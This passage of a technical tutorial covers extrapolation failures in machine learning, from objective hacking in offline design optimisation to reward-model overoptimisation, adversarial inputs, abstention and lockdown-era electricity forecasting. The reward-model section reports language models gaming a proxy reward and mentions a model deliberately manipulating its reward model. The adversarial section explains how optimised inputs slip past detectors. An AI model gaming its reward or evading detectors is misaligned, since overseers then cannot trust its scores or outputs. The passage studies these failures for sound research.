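4. Repeat, and record how often the choice is overrated.

About 300 rounds without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. Limits set by testing selected candidates, with the same 120 evaluations, failed at most 15% of the time. The result applies only to the model and source of candidates used in the test, so the analyst has to repeat the test after refitting the model or changing the source.

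### Designs optimised against fixed data

Researchers often have to find a better protein, robot or material using only the results of past experiments. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an optimiser can exploit a model's errors outside its training data, and calls this "objective hacking".

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tested optimisation against learned models on seven design tasks. The plain method fits a neural network to past designs, then changes a design in small steps that raise the network's prediction. For the body of an ant-like simulated robot, the best of 128 designs found this way scored 0.293, while the best design in the training data scored 0.565. Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the score only to 0.445. The plain method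 worked well on other tasks, such as superconductor design, where it scored 0.518, compared with 0.399 for the best training example.

Their remedy, the conservative objective model, uses the optimiser during training to find inputs that the network may be overrating. Each training step has three parts:

1. Start from a training design and run 50 steps of the search on the current network.
2. Lower the network's prediction for the design where the search ends, and raise its prediction for the training designs to compensate.
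3. Reduce the squared error on the training data as usual.

The network therefore minimises

½ × average squared error + α × (average prediction at searched designs − average prediction at training designs)

The final search also takes 50 steps, so it should stay in the region where training has lowered the predictions. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the network and the true function, that if α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true value, though the model can still overrate individual designs.

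The conservative model was the only method to beat the best training design on all seven tasks. Its average normalised score was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method and 0.750 for the plain search. The plain search scored higher on a DNA design task, 0.977 to 0.945, but the difference was about the size of the variation between runs.

On the ant-like robot, later methods have made little progress beyond the conservative model's score of 0.944. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.941 for its own method and 0.958 for an earlier one. On superconductors, the best score in its comparison is 0.514, no better than the plain search in 2021. One possible reason is that, in the 2021 version of the benchmark, the "true" critical temperature of a new material came from a random forest, which cannot predict a value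 above those in its own training data.

Lyu and colleagues argue that ranking designs correctly matters more for optimisation than predicting their values accurately. They therefore train a network to rank the best fifth of past designs above the rest. This can help, but a model that ranks the training designs correctly may still misrank designs outside the data. For example, the line 2x + 1.5 ranks all eleven training inputs correctly, but an optimiser using it still chooses x = 30.

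They also conclude that no method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation when the best designs lie far enough from the data. Their theorem is weaker. It gives an upper limit on the ranking error, and although this limit rises with distance, the actual error could be much smaller. In their experiment on a standard two-dimensional test function, the ranking error did rise with distance for all three methods they compared.

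### What caution costs

A simpler remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from the training data:

score = prediction − λ × (distance to the nearest training input)²

For the line 2x + 1.5, the highest score is at x = 10 + 1/λ, provided this is at most 30. With λ = 0.2, the optimiser picks x = 15, the true best input. With λ = 0.05 it picks x = 30, and with λ = 1 it picks x = 11, where the output is 20.9, only slightly above the best training output.

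The right λ depends on what happens beyond x = 10. On the earlier curve, y = x + 0.05x², the best choice up to x = 30 is 30, where the output is 75. The same penalty of λ = 0.2 would stop the optimiser at x = 13.75, where the output is 23.2. A penalty discourages real improvements as well as false ones, because both are high predictions far from the data.

Conservative models have the same difficulty. Trabucco and colleagues note that if α is too large, the optimiser can't leave the training data. Instead of fixing α, they limited how far the average prediction at the searched designs could exceed the average at the training designs, using one limit for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones. These limits worked across their benchmark, but they could check this only because the benchmark supplied scores for new designs.

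Caution can be a greater disadvantage when the optimiser can test some of its choices. In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN with a radial-basis network on five problems with 1,000 variables, where lower outputs were better. On one problem, the radial-basis network's predictions kept falling as inputs moved away from the data, from 2 × 10¹⁷ to −7 × 10¹⁹. TabPFN's predictions stayed close to the average training output, about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

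TabPFN had lower prediction error than the radial-basis network in all ten of Han and colleagues' accuracy tests on these problems, but the search that used TabPFN found worse solutions on all five problems. Han and colleagues suggest that the radial-basis network's optimistic predictions led the search to explore more. If a distant candidate turns out to be bad, a true evaluation corrects the model, so the mistake wastes only one test. TabPFN doesn't do worse with every search method. On smaller problems, a search using TabPFN did significantly better than one using a Gaussian process in 71 of 87 comparisons and worse in only 2.

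### Reinforcement learning from a fixed record

Errors outside the data can spread when a model has to choose a whole sequence of actions. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. They update the estimate towards

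reward now + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in the next situation)

where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose each step earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, so the true value is 100. If the network wrongly gives some untried action in the next situation a value of 150, the update target for the current action becomes 1 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.5. The error passes almost undiminished to the step before, and from there to earlier steps.

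Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this "extrapolation error". A system that can still act will try the overrated action, get a lower reward than it predicted and correct the estimate, but a system that learns from a fixed record never gets that correction.

They demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot and three kinds of record. The first came from a million steps with a lot of random variation in the actions, and the second from a million steps by an expert. For the third, two copies of the same learning algorithm trained on the same growing record, but only one controlled the robot. In all three experiments, the learner that didn't control the robot did much worse than the one that had collected the data. The third result is the most striking, because both copies had the same data and the gap appeared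 in every trial. With the expert's record, the learner soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates kept growing without settling.

Their remedy restricts which actions the system can choose. One network proposes actions similar to those in the recorded data, a second adjusts them slightly, and the system takes the one with the highest estimated value. To penalise unfamiliar situations, it also gives more weight to the lower of two value estimates. In every test, the restricted method matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. Simple imitation did better than the restricted method on the expert's data, as one would expect.

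For problems with a finite number of situations and predictable outcomes, they proved that a basic version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any situation in the record. This version can only recombine recorded actions, so it will not find the best action if nobody ever tried it. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods also did worse on Atari games than the policy that supplied their data.

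### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges. They train it on people's choices between pairs of answers and then adjust the language model to get higher scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as this adjustment continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ones and trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers ranked by those scores.

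They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of change by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original. The true reward followed these curves:

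best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β log d)

In both formulas, the gain rises and then falls as d increases. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula, although the extrapolation was shorter than the values of n suggest, because d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

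Random errors alone can't easily explain the fall. If the reward model's errors are normal and independent of true quality, a higher score still means a better answer on average, though the improvement is smaller than the increase in score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers moving outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where length helps.

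Penalising the divergence stopped the optimisation earlier but didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence. This result could depend on the training settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

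More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for M comparisons and a divergence of at most K:

achievable gain ∝ √(smaller of log M and K)

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For best-of-n sampling, the bounds imply that the useful number of answers grows at a rate between √M and M.

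They tested the rule by training reward models of three sizes on the choices of a much larger one. For the smallest, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so it can explain why gains stop but not why a reward model that generalises badly makes answers worse.

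Both studies used another model as the "true" judge, so neither measures how far that judge's scores differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also expect their curves to stop fitting if a language model becomes capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An attacker is an optimiser with a harmful goal, such as getting a classifier to accept a meaningless image with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) traces this weakness to networks behaving almost linearly. Like logistic regression, such networks classify inputs far from the boundary between classes very confidently, even when the inputs are meaningless. The theorem on scaling up the inputs of ReLU networks describes the extreme case of this behaviour.

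Near-linearity also lets small changes add up. If changing each of 10,000 pixels slightly shifts the gap between two class scores by 0.001 per pixel, all in the same direction, the gap shifts by 10. That is enough to turn an even choice between the two classes into 99.995% confidence in one of them. If each pixel changes by 0.01, the altered picture is only 1 unit from the original in Euclidean distance, whereas two pictures whose pixels differ by 0.3 on average are at least 30 units apart. A detector based on pixel distance will therefore usually accept the altered picture.

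Training a model on random nonsense inputs helps, but it isn't enough. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images. The networks learned this for ordinary noise, but a search of nearby images still found some that they classified confidently. The researchers then trained the networks on the most confidently classified image they could find near each noise image. This lowered confidence much more reliably, including on unrelated photographs. Like the conservative objective model, this method searches for inputs where the model's predictions are too high and lowers them.

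A distance detector needs the same kind of test. A detector that catches 95% of a random set of unfamiliar inputs misses one in twenty, so someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one past it. If the detector uses learned features, an attacker may also find inputs that look nothing like the training data but have similar features, as the red car and the ripe tomato did.

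Testers should therefore search for inputs that the detector accepts and the model gets wrong, using a stronger search than the developers used in training. Hein and colleagues, for example, used 40 search steps in training and 200 in testing. A failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists, since a better search might find one.

Even a detector that fails this test can limit the model's error. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the detector raises an alarm for any input more than one unit from its nearest training input. An optimiser that has to avoid the alarm picks x = 11, where the line predicts 23.5 and the true output is 20.9. The error of 2.6 is larger than any in the training data, but far smaller than the 61.5 at x = 30.

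## Deciding what to do with a flagged input

When an alarm sounds, someone has to decide what to do with the input. There are five main options.

| Option | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A person or another method can handle the case better | Staff time, delay or no answer at all |
| Fall back on a simpler rule or a physical model | The fallback is more accurate than the model on such inputs | Lower accuracy after every false alarm |
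| Extrapolate on a stated assumption | The assumption holds outside the data | Large errors if it fails |
| Re-express the features | The relation stays the same in terms of the new features | Expert work, and some lost information |
| Collect data | Someone can measure the new conditions in time | Money and delay |

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

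p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is above zero only if p is above 0.8, so the model should answer only then. More generally, if a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L and abstaining is worth A, answering is better when

p > (L + A) ÷ (L + G)

If abstaining means paying a specialist, which loses 1 point, then A = −1 and the threshold drops to 0.6. This is Chow's rule with a threshold calculated from the points assigned to each outcome.

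It is hard to find p for a flagged input. In the "on target" example, the three-neighbour model has a vote share of 100% at x = 30. Using that share as p gives an expected score of 1, but the vote share ignores distance, and the model's wrong answer scores −4.

Checking the model's probabilities on a test set doesn't solve this. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to its answer on each of 1,000 test inputs and is right on 900 of them, so its probabilities look perfect. If 50 of those inputs are unfamiliar and the model is right on only 20 of them, answering those 50 loses 100 points. The check misses this because the model is right on 880 of the other 950 inputs, which keeps its overall accuracy at 90%.

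The analyst can estimate p better by counting how often the model was right on flagged examples from held-out clusters or periods. The estimate has to account for how many alarms will be false. In the earlier example of 590 alarms, 495 were false alarms on familiar inputs and 95 were correct alarms on unfamiliar ones. If the model is right on 95% of the familiar inputs and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, it is right on about 85% of all flagged inputs, so abstaining on every alarm would lower the total score. If a stricter detector's alarms were half false and half correct, the model would be right on 62.5% of flagged inputs, and abstaining would be the better choice.

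### Training a network to abstain by default

Kang and colleagues found a use for the tendency of networks to drift towards the best constant answer. They trained a network to predict the score of every possible action, which means choosing each class or abstaining, and then took the action with the highest predicted score. The network minimises squared error, so its best constant answer is the average score of each action in training. With ten equally common classes, the average score for always choosing the same class is

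0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always scores 0. A network that has drifted all the way to these averages therefore abstains.

The researchers tested this method on small photographs with added noise and on three datasets whose test images showed the training classes in new styles or new subtypes. On familiar images, it scored about as well as an ordinary classifier. As the images became less familiar, it abstained more often and outscored the classifier by a wider margin. It did slightly worse than an ideal rule that used a classifier's probabilities after the researchers had corrected them with the unfamiliar test images themselves.

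The ordinary classifier in this comparison never abstained, which made it easy to beat. If its probabilities also drifted towards 10% for each class, the highest would fall below 80%, and a simple threshold would make it abstain too. The experiment doesn't show that training on scores is better than using such a threshold. Kang and colleagues say their method probably doesn't beat the best existing ones.

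The default also depends on how common the classes are. In the earlier example where 98% of the training patients were healthy, always answering "healthy" would score 0.98 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.9 on average, so the network would still default to "healthy". If missing a disease lost 100 points instead of 4, the average would be −1.02 and the network would default to abstaining. The developer therefore has to calculate the default before training.

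Kang and colleagues also found cases, with other training tasks, in which networks don't drift towards the best constant answer. Adversarial images of digits moved a classifier's outputs farther from that answer than ordinary digits did. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards its best constant answer when the researchers blurred the faces, but moved away from it when they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

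### Falling back on a physical model

Abstaining is impossible when the next step of a calculation needs a number. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) studies a climate model that simulates the atmosphere on a coarse grid and uses a machine-learned correction to reduce its errors. Each corrected state feeds into the next step, so a bad correction can push the simulation away from the training data, where later corrections are likely to be worse. These simulations often became unstable and crashed.

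*Improving the Reliability of ML‐Corrected Climate Models With Novelty Detection* (2023) tests a learned correction to a physical climate model that is switched off for flagged inputs. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training inputs and flags any input outside it. In a year-long simulation, this gave better temperature and rainfall forecasts than either the physical model alone or a correction that was always on. The paper also reports that such corrections often introduce new errors in the upper atmosphere, and that their performance varies with the random seed used in training.

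This fallback was available because the physical model could run without the correction. Without a physical model, an analyst can fall back on a simpler statistical model, such as a linear regression.

### A straight line from the edge of the data

Hsieh tested that idea on six environmental datasets: the flow of two Canadian rivers, the sediment in a third, rainfall in Vancouver, wind speed in Jersey and fine-particle pollution in Beijing. The nonlinear model was an average of 100 small neural networks. Hsieh flagged a test input if its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data was above the 99th percentile for training inputs and it was farther from the centre than its nearest training input. The networks generally had smaller errors than linear regression on unflagged inputs, but this advantage largely disappeared on flagged ones, where some runs were far worse.

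Hsieh's remedy keeps the networks where there are data and continues their predictions in a straight line outside. For a flagged input x, take a point a at the edge of the data and a point b farther inside, on the line from x through a. With f as the networks' average prediction, the replacement is

f(a) + |x − a| × (f(a) − f(b)) ÷ |a − b|

Hsieh calculates this four times, twice along the line through the nearest training input and twice along the line towards the centre. The final prediction is the median of the four results and f(x), the networks' own prediction.

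Suppose the networks follow the true curve of the running example up to x = 10. For x = 30, a is always 10, and Hsieh's rules put b at 0, 5, 5 and 7.5. The four results are 45, 50, 50 and 52.5. Adding any fifth number leaves the median at 50, so the method predicts 50 even if the networks output a million. The true value is 75, so the prediction is still 25 too low because the method assumes a straight line.

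In the tests, the continued line tended to have smaller errors on flagged inputs than both the networks and linear regression, and it got rid of most of the very bad runs. It was no better than linear regression at ranking the outputs. The clearest success was on the Stave River, where the snow cover in one winter held 231 mm of water, compared with at most 64 mm in the training data. The networks predicted far too much flow and linear regression too little, while the continued line did well.

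A routine correction can hide a model's failure, as it did with the Beijing data. In July 2012 accumulated rain reached 223 mm, more than four times the training maximum of 51.1 mm. Pollution fell because rain washes particles out of the air. In one run, most of the 100 networks predicted large negative concentrations, but many predicted large positive ones. Hsieh replaced negative averages with zero, since a concentration can't be negative. Most runs then looked reasonable, and the few with large positive averages looked like isolated accidents, although all the runs were extrapolating equally far.

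Hsieh recommends either using a linear method or warning that no reliable prediction is possible, but doesn't claim that a linear method will always do better.

### Modelling the tail with extreme value theory

Sometimes the question is how large an output could get, such as how high a river might rise. Extreme value theory answers it with an assumption about the tail of a distribution, the part that contains its rarest and largest values. For outputs above a high threshold u, it uses the generalised Pareto distribution, which Engelke and colleagues give as

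P(Y ≤ y, given Y > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + γ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess over u, and γ sets how quickly large values become rarer. The tail is heavy and has no upper limit if γ is positive, is exponential if γ is zero, and ends at u − σ/γ if γ is negative.

Inverting the formula gives the level that Y exceeds with a small probability q, where q₀ is the probability of exceeding u:

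level ≈ u + (σ/γ) × ((q₀/q)^γ − 1)

Suppose an analyst has 2,000 days of river flow, and 100 of them are above u = 100 cubic metres per second, so q₀ is 5%. The analyst wants the flow that the river exceeds on one day in 20,000, which is ten times rarer than anything the analyst can estimate directly from the record. With σ = 20, the answer is 238 if γ = 0, 200 if γ = −0.1 and 299 if γ = 0.1. A typical error in estimating γ from 100 values is about 0.1, so much of this range is consistent with the data.

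The method assumes that the tail approaches the generalised Pareto form, which is true of most familiar distributions, and that u is high enough for the approximation to be good. Raising u improves the approximation but leaves fewer values for estimating σ and γ. The method also assumes that the future follows the same distribution as the past, so a new dam upstream would invalidate the estimate.

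None of this predicts the output at x = 30 in the running example, because it concerns rare outputs, not unfamiliar inputs. Some versions let σ and γ vary with the features, but they estimate both from training examples with similar features, so they still require familiar inputs.

Engelke and colleagues describe other methods for extreme inputs, including progression and engression. Progression first converts the input and output to a common scale based on their ranks and estimated tails. On that scale, the typical output is in many cases close to a linear function of the input when the input is large, and the relative error stays under control up to a limit that depends on the sample size. Engression assumes that noise is added to the input before f is applied, so that y = f(x + noise). If the noise sometimes adds 2 to an input of 10, the outputs at x = 10 already contain information about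 f at 12. They contain no such information if the noise affects the output directly, as measurement error does.

### Re-expressing the features

An input can be outside the training range in one set of units and inside it in another, as the sine curve was after the change to sin x and cos x. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) used this to prepare models for a warmer climate. Their neural networks predict how storms, turbulence and radiation heat and moisten the air at scales too small for a climate model's grid. They trained the networks on a simulated planet 4 K colder than a reference climate and tested them on one 4 K warmer than the reference.

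Air can hold roughly 7% more water vapour per degree of warming, so 8 K of warming raises the maximum by about 70%. A network that uses the absolute amount of vapour therefore receives values far above its training range. Relative humidity divides that amount by the maximum at the same temperature, so it stays mostly between 0 and 1 in either climate. The researchers also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries from the surface according to how far the near-surface air is from saturation.

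The table gives the average squared errors, in W²/m⁴.

| Model | Training climate | 8 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original features | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, new features | 295 | 671 |
| Neural network, original features | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, new features | 169 | 422 |

With the original features, the network was more accurate than the other model in the training climate but much less accurate than it in the warm climate. The new features cut the network's warm-climate error by about 80%. Most of the remaining rise in error, from 169 to 422, is probably due to the warm climate being harder to predict, because a network trained directly on that climate with the original features still had an error of 362.

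The new features helped less when the planet changed in other ways. When the researchers moved the cold-trained network from the simulated planet, which had no continents, to an Earth-like one, the new features cut its error from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression with the original features had an error of only 242. For the warm-trained network, the error fell only from 1,354 to 1,241. A network moved from the cold Earth-like planet to the one without continents had a larger error with the new features (312) than with the original ones (247). One reason may be that evaporation over land doesn't follow the rule behind the rescaling.

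To find such features, Beucler and colleagues recommend starting from a known physical relation, checking that the new feature has a similar distribution in both climates, and testing it in a linear model that trains quickly before moving to a network. They chose their features by how well models trained on the cold climate did in the reference climate, and kept the warmest climate for the final test. The order also mattered, because changing the temperature feature seemed to do harm until they had changed the humidity feature too. Even if each feature's distribution matches, the combinations may not, so a distance check on the new features is still worthwhile.

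A computer can also learn the new features. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, trained a network to compress inputs from two climates 4 K apart into features with similar distributions in both. The network learned to predict outputs from the cooler climate only. Its predictions accounted for 75% of the variation in the cooler climate and 53% in the warmer one. With hand-made features, relative humidity and buoyancy, the figures were 72% and 46%, and with the original features they were 72% and 26%. The learned features gave the most accurate predictions on average, but results with the hand-made ones varied less between training runs. Learning the features also requires inputs from the warmer climate, though not outputs, so the analyst has to know or simulate those conditions in advance.

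### Choosing where to collect data

Of the possible remedies, only new measurements replace an assumption with evidence. An analyst can decide where to take them by mapping each location's distance from the training data. On the map of South American plant species, Schumacher and colleagues found the largest distances in Patagonia, parts of the Andes and short stretches of the west coast. They also counted the training plots similar to each location, and this count was low in the western Amazon too. They suggest using such counts to plan fieldwork, as geologists use the spacing of their samples to decide where to drill or dig next.

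The best place to measure depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Suppose the analyst in the running example can take only one more measurement, and future inputs could be anywhere up to x = 30. To keep every input as close as possible to a training input, the analyst should measure at x = 23.3, which puts every input within 6.7 units of one. Measuring at x = 30 would leave x = 20 ten units from the nearest training input.

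A measurement at x = 30 is better for choosing between models than one at x = 12. The three rules that perfectly fit the training data predict 15, 55 and 75 at x = 30, so one measurement would show which is closest even with one unit of noise. At x = 12 they predict 15, 19 and 19.2, and the same noise would hide the difference between the last two. Measuring at x = 30 would also reduce the typical effect of noise on the quadratic model's prediction there from 21 units to about 1.

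New measurements take time, though, and sometimes the analyst has to make predictions before any exist.

### Electricity forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

Electricity companies faced that problem in March 2020. They schedule power stations using forecasts of demand, and lockdowns changed demand within days. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe what happened at the French company EDF, where they worked. Its main model adds up smooth curves for features such as the temperature, the time of year and recent demand. The average error, usually around 1% of demand, rose to around 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

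On the lockdown days, the temperature and the day of the week were ordinary, so a detector that used only those features would not have flagged them. The relation between those features and demand had changed. If the data had included a lockdown feature, the same days would have counted as extrapolation, because that feature would have been zero throughout the training data. Whether a failure looks like an unfamiliar input or a changed relation can therefore depend on which features the analyst recorded.

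The researchers then tested several remedies on the same months, using a version of the model trained on data up to August 2019. One was a Kalman filter, which multiplies each curve by a factor and adjusts the factors after every forecast error. For a single factor with a constant feature of 1, the adjustment is

new factor = old factor + P ÷ (P + σ²) × (latest error)

where P is the uncertainty about the factor and σ² is the variance of the noise. After some 3,000 days of stable data, P is tiny and each error changes the factor by only about 0.03% of its size. The researchers therefore told the filter that a break had occurred, by raising P to about σ² on the first day of lockdown. The next adjustment is then about half the error.

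Italy had locked down a week earlier, so they also measured how the coefficients of a similar Italian model had changed and applied the same changes to the French model, scaled for the size of the country. A third method forecast every day as if it were a Saturday, because the daily pattern of demand had come to resemble a Saturday's. Finally, they combined twelve forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the combined forecast.

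| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, with break | Not applicable | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Changes copied from Italy | Not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

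The filter was almost useless until someone specified the break, which suggests that human knowledge of the lockdown mattered more than the updating method. The Italian changes helped most over the first two days, when they gave a typical error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the original model and 2,674 MW for one of the Kalman filters with a break. They later made the forecasts worse, when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. The Saturday forecast was the worst of these methods in the first month, but leaving it out of the mix raised the mix's error from 2.54% to 3.01%. It predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so their errors partly cancelled.

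The test was retrospective and used observed temperatures instead of forecasts, so errors in live use would have been somewhat larger. The study doesn't report how accurate the experts' corrections were.

Other operators had similar trouble. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that California's grid operator overestimated demand by 5.39% in April 2020, compared with 1.28% a year earlier, and proposes adding data on people's movements as a feature. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) estimates that such data could improve lockdown forecasts by nearly 25–40%, or 2 to 4 percentage points. Its method still needs a few forecast errors from the lockdown itself to learn how movement relates to demand.

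Adapting quickly can also cause errors once conditions return to normal. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) forecast load in France and Germany a year ahead. Forecasts made during the spring 2020 lockdowns carried the low demand forward and stayed unrealistically low for much of the following year. When the researchers added a feature for lockdown days, the forecast level returned to its earlier range, with a temporary drop of 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany. However, the researchers knew the lockdown dates only in retrospect, and a forecaster in April 2020 would have had to guess when the lockdowns would end.
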